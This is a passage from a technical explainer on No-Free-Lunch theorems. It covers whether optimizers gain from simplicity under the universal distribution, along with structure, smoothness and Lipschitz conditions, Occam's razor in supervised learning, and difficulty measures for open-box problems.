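Dingle and Hutter consider the complexity of the candidate solutions instead. They argue that sampling solutions according to algorithmic probability, which favors those with short descriptions, may be effective. This method would soon find a needle at the string of 20 ones. But most 20-bit strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so the method has no advantage if the needle is equally likely to be at any string.

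## Can one optimizer do well on all compressible problems?

A function with a short description isn't necessarily easy to optimize. But such functions might be easy on average, in which case one optimizer could do well on most problems that people encounter.

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the optimistic view. For every universe in which an action earns $5, there is another in which the same action loses $5, so no strategy wins in all of them. But we live in only one universe, and it is far more orderly than a random arrangement of atoms. Human intelligence works in it, so no theorem of this kind can rule out a machine that works at least as well. The article accepts that some such theorems do apply to our universe, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which prohibits perpetual motion.

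This is a good reason to reject the uniform average over all functions. But to find out how much an optimizer can gain, one has to choose another average and prove a result about it.

### An average that favors simple functions

Everitt and colleagues chose the universal distribution, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It gives each function f the probability

m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f))

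where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity when X and Y are known, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one function's shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's, the function is 1,024 times as probable. Up to a constant factor, flipping a coin for each bit of a program and running the result gives the same distribution. It therefore suits someone who knows only that some program generated the objective function. It favors short programs, but no particular kind of pattern.

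Under this distribution there is a free lunch once X is large enough. The proof compares two needle functions. The first has its 1 at the first point in X, so a program of fixed length can describe it however large X is. The second has its 1 at a point chosen so that the function takes at least log2 |X| − 1 bits to describe. Such a point must exist, because there are too few shorter programs to describe all |X| needle functions. The first function is therefore more probable when X is large. But both functions belong to the same permutation closure, and NFL holds only if all functions in a closure are equally probable.

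This proves only that optimizers differ on some measure. For optimization time, Everitt and colleagues compare two optimizers that differ only in when they check two points, one at a simple position and one at a position with no short description. Both optimizers leave these points until they have checked nearly all the others. If they have seen only 0s by then, the simple point is more likely to be the maximum, so the optimizer that tries it first has a better chance of finishing one evaluation earlier. This proves that an advantage exists, but the advantage in this example is tiny.

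Streeter had already proved in 2003 that NFL fails under a distribution of this kind. Everitt and colleagues describe the conditions of that proof as highly technical, while their own theorems require only that X be large enough.

### Why the average time still grows with the number of points

However, Everitt and colleagues also proved that under the universal distribution, the expected optimization time grows in proportion to |X| for every optimizer.

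They first proved this for optimizers that a computer can run. A short program can simulate such an optimizer on every function from X to Y and output one whose maximum the optimizer finds only at the last point. This program consists of the optimizer's code and a fixed number of extra instructions, so it doesn't get longer as X grows. Each optimizer's worst function is therefore simple, and its probability never falls below some constant c_a. Since the optimizer needs |X| evaluations on that function, it needs at least c_a · |X| evaluations on average.

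No computer can run the best possible optimizer for the universal distribution, because the distribution can't be computed exactly. Everitt and colleagues used the needle functions to get a bound that covers such optimizers too. Describing a needle function takes about log2 |X| bits plus a constant, so each one has a probability of at least some constant divided by |X|. There are |X| of them, so their total probability is at least a constant c_N, however large X is. Every optimizer averages (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on equally likely needle functions, so its overall average is at least c_N · (|X| + 1)/2.

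Optimizers can differ greatly in speed even when the average number of evaluations each needs grows in proportion to |X|. Suppose that a needle among 2^20 points has a 50 percent chance of being at one simple point and is otherwise equally likely to be at any other point. An optimizer that checks the simple point first needs 262,145 evaluations on average, while one that checks it last needs 786,432. Doubling the number of points roughly doubles both averages, so the first optimizer remains about three times as fast.

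The constants can also be extremely small. Everitt and colleagues put c_a at around 2^−100 for an optimizer with a 100-bit program. The lower limit for 20-bit strings is then 2^−80 evaluations, which is no restriction. The limit reaches one evaluation for 100-bit strings and about a billion for 130-bit strings, of which there are more than 10^39.

An optimizer's average can also be far from its usual performance. Suppose that needle functions have a total probability of one in a million, and that an optimizer solves every other function in 100 evaluations. For 60-bit strings, its average is about 576 billion evaluations, although it almost always finishes in 100. The theorem rules out a small average on large sets of points, but it doesn't rule out an optimizer that is fast on nearly every problem it is given.

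Droste, Jansen and Wegener had shown in their 2002 "almost no free lunch" theorem that an optimizer can also fail on functions very similar to those it does well on. In a simple version of the argument, an optimizer does well on some function of 60-bit strings. In a million evaluations it can visit only a million of the 2^60 strings, so at least one string has a chance of about one in a trillion, or less, of being visited. If that string's value is raised above all the others, the optimizer will almost certainly miss it. The altered function differs from the original at a single point and takes only about 60 more bits to describe. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that every optimizer has many such altered functions, including some that are hardly more complex than the original.

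### Structure and smoothness

Everitt and colleagues concluded that optimization needs a criterion other than Kolmogorov complexity, but were unsure what it should be. Borenstein and Poli had looked for one in 2006.

In *The no free lunch and realistic search algorithms*, Borenstein and Poli proved an NFL result for a set of functions that is not closed under permutation, by considering only one performance measure. Functions that count the ones in a string, except for a higher value at one unknown string, behave the same way. Optimizers differ on them by some measures but not in average optimization time.

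Borenstein and Poli (2006) formally defined structure in *Classes of Problems in the Black Box Scenario*. They call two functions structurally identical if a rearrangement of the points that preserves all distances turns one into the other. For bit strings, this means reordering the bit positions, swapping 0 and 1 in some of them, or both. They argue that many common algorithms perform equally well on structurally identical functions.

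The size of the class matters. For a function that counts ones in 20-bit strings, the class contains one function for every target string, each counting the bits that match its target. These functions are a tiny part of the permutation closure, and a hill climber that flips each bit once solves any of them in at most 21 evaluations. For a needle function, the class is the whole permutation closure, so NFL applies. The functions within each class share the same structure, but only the structure of the counting functions guides the search.

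Borenstein and Poli then used their distance between information landscapes to compare classes. The structural distance between f and g is the smallest distance between f and any function in g's class. They argue that an algorithm can be efficient on a group of functions only if the structural distances between those functions are small. In their examples, one algorithm could probably solve both counting ones and a deceptive function, but probably not both counting ones and a needle function.

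A 20-bit trap function shows why the deceptive case is possible. Its values rise with the number of 0s, but the string of 20 ones has the highest value. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns it into a function that counts ones, except that the string of 20 zeros has the highest value. This function differs from counting ones only in comparisons with that string, so the structural distance between them is at most 0.000002. A climber that also tries the opposite string whenever it reaches a peak solves both functions in at most 22 evaluations.

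But a small distance doesn't guarantee an efficient algorithm. If the hidden maximum can be at any string instead of only the opposite one, the distance is still at most 0.000002, yet finding the maximum takes as long on average as finding a needle. A large distance doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm either. If one optimizer is quick on one class and another is quick on a second class, a program can alternate between them and take at most about twice as long. Needle functions are hard on their own, so we learn little about distance from the failure to solve them together with counting functions.

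The same paper compares two forms of the problem of satisfying a logical formula. Borenstein and Poli treat instances of the basic form, SAT, as needle functions, possibly with several needles. In MAXSAT, an assignment's value is the number of clauses it makes true, so one assignment can be better than another without satisfying the whole formula. Even so, they find two MAXSAT instances with a large structural distance between them. They note that a single algorithm would have better prospects if most instances were similar and only a few were not.

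Smoothness is a more direct way to describe functions whose values guide a search. Moraglio and Borenstein (2009), in *A Gaussian Random Field Model of Smooth Fitness Landscapes*, drew random functions in which nearby strings tend to have similar values. In their experiments the correlation between two values was

ρ(r) = exp(−3r/l)

where r is the number of bits in which the strings differ. The "correlation length" l is the distance at which the correlation has fallen to about 0.05, so a larger l makes the function smoother.

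They generated 50 functions on 12-bit strings for each whole number l from 1 to 12, and ran two kinds of local search and a genetic algorithm 100 times on each function. All three algorithms found the maximum faster as l increased, although the improvement was small beyond about l = 7. At l = 1 and 2, the genetic algorithm and one of the local searches did worse than random search, mainly because they re-evaluated some points.

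These smooth functions typically have no short description, because each is made from 4,096 independent random numbers that can be recovered from it. Their values still guided the search. Smoothness can therefore help even when a function is not compressible in the strong sense of having a short program.

Smoothness still doesn't guarantee good performance on an individual function. Moraglio and Borenstein took a function with l = 12 and swapped its highest and lowest values. The measured correlations barely changed, but all three algorithms now did worse than random search. A statistical test showed that the altered function was extremely unlikely to have come from the random model. Their results therefore support using smoothness to predict average performance over a distribution of functions, at least for 12-bit strings. They could not test much longer strings because the computation needed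 to generate the functions grows exponentially with the number of bits.

A Lipschitz condition limits how fast values can change, instead of how they correlate. It requires

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

where d is the distance between two points and L is a constant. Suppose that L = 1 for 20-bit strings, and that an optimizer has found a value of 18. If another string has the value 10, no string within eight bit flips of it can have a value above 18. One evaluation has then ruled out 263,950 strings, about a quarter of the total. An evaluation of a needle function usually rules out only one.

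However, a needle function also satisfies the condition with L = 1, because its values never differ by more than 1. The condition alone can't guarantee that an optimizer will find the maximum quickly, but it makes good solutions easier to find. With L = 1, every string within five bit flips of the maximum has a value within 5 of the best. About 2 percent of 20-bit strings are that close, so random search finds one after about 48 evaluations on average.

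Moraglio and Borenstein argue that someone who knows the objective function can choose an algorithm's moves so that L is small. Without any knowledge of the function, there is no reason to prefer one set of moves to another, and NFL applies again.

### Why learning is different

A preference for simplicity helps more in supervised learning, where a program sees labeled examples and predicts the labels of other items. NFL theorems also exist for this setting, and they show that no learner does better than guessing when averaged over all possible labelings. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare this average to believing, after 1,000 years of blue skies, that the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

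Their learner chooses the simplest function that fits all the labeled examples and uses it to label the rest. When the items themselves are simple to describe and the labeled examples are a small random part of a large set, its error rate is at most roughly

2 · K(f) / (number of labeled examples)

leaving out some constants. A labeling rule with a 1,000-bit description and 100,000 labeled examples would give an error rate of at most about 2 percent. No computer can run this learner exactly, but Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression programs could approximate it.

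Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, present evidence that ordinary neural networks have a similar preference. They turned data tables, such as airline delay records, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks predicted the labels well, although the images had no meaningful spatial pattern. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as their complexity increased, and even untrained language models favored simple ones.

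Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a program can choose the right learner automatically. With 20,000 labeled items for validation, it could choose among 100 million classifiers, and the chosen classifier's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. They conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle many kinds of data. Their evidence covers only the data and networks they studied, so it doesn't guarantee that such a learner can handle every simple rule. They note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't carry out many simple algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation per input.

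Lattimore and Hutter leave optimization aside because an optimizer's actions affect what it observes next. In one of their examples, the label of each 4-bit string is its first bit, and the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. Random examples would almost certainly have included both labels. But an optimizer chooses its own examples, and if it tests only points where it expects high values, it may never see the points that would correct its mistake. Everitt and colleagues describe the same conflict between learning about the function and testing the point that currently looks best.

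Supervised learning and optimization also have different goals. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere for a needle function on 20-bit strings is wrong about only one string in a million, which is an excellent result for supervised learning. The same prediction is useless for optimization, because the string it gets wrong is the optimum.

### Simple solutions and known functions

Dingle and Hutter study the complexity of a function's best solution, rather than of the function itself. A program can evaluate every n-bit string and print the best. If n is known, describing that solution therefore takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing the function. When the function has a description of fixed length, as counting ones does, so does at least one of its maxima.

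This doesn't contradict the results on needle functions. A typical needle function is simple only compared with its table of values. Its description takes about n bits, which is as long as the solution itself, so the solution isn't simple.

A complex function can also have a simple solution. In one of Dingle and Hutter's examples, a physical model has a different positive weight for each pair of variables, and each weight is added to the total when both variables in the pair are 1. Listing the weights may take many bits, but setting every variable to 1 always gives the maximum.

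Their proposed search draws solutions according to algorithmic probability, so a solution with complexity K has a probability of about 2^−K and takes about 2^K samples to find on average. If the best 100-bit string has a 30-bit description, the search needs about a billion samples, compared with about 10^30 for uniform sampling. If the best string has no short description, the search is slower than uniform sampling by at most a constant factor.

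The method is still subject to Everitt and colleagues' lower limit. A needle with a k-bit description has a probability of about 2^−k under the universal distribution and takes about 2^k samples to find. Each of the |X| needle functions therefore adds roughly the same amount to the average number of samples.

Counting samples also leaves out the computation needed to produce them. A short program that prints the best solution may first try all 2^n strings. Dingle and Hutter acknowledge that they ignore this computation and that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. They suggest approximations and relate their method to Levin search, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

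Running time is part of the difficulty measure that Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, propose for "open-box" problems, in which the solver can read the objective function's formula. They define difficulty as

D = min [ℓ(p) + log2 t(p)]

where ℓ(p) is the length of a program p in bits, t(p) is its running time, and the minimum is over all programs that solve the problem. The program has to output a proof that its answer is correct to the required precision. Otherwise a very short program could often just print the answer.

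For example, the maximum of 3x² + x between −1 and 1 is at x = 1. The proof is short. The derivative is 0 only at x = −1/6, so the maximum must be there or at one of the two endpoints, and the solver can compare those three values without trying any other points.

Because of the logarithm, storing knowledge in the program adds about as much to D as finding it by search. Searching a million points takes about a million steps, which adds about 20 bits to D. Storing the position of the best point in the program also adds about 20 bits, although the proof may add more. Alpcan and colleagues leave open how to calculate D in practice.

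A needle function becomes easy in this setting if its formula gives the needle's position, because the solver can read it off. But if the needle is defined as the only assignment that satisfies a logical formula, its position is implicit and may still be hard to find.
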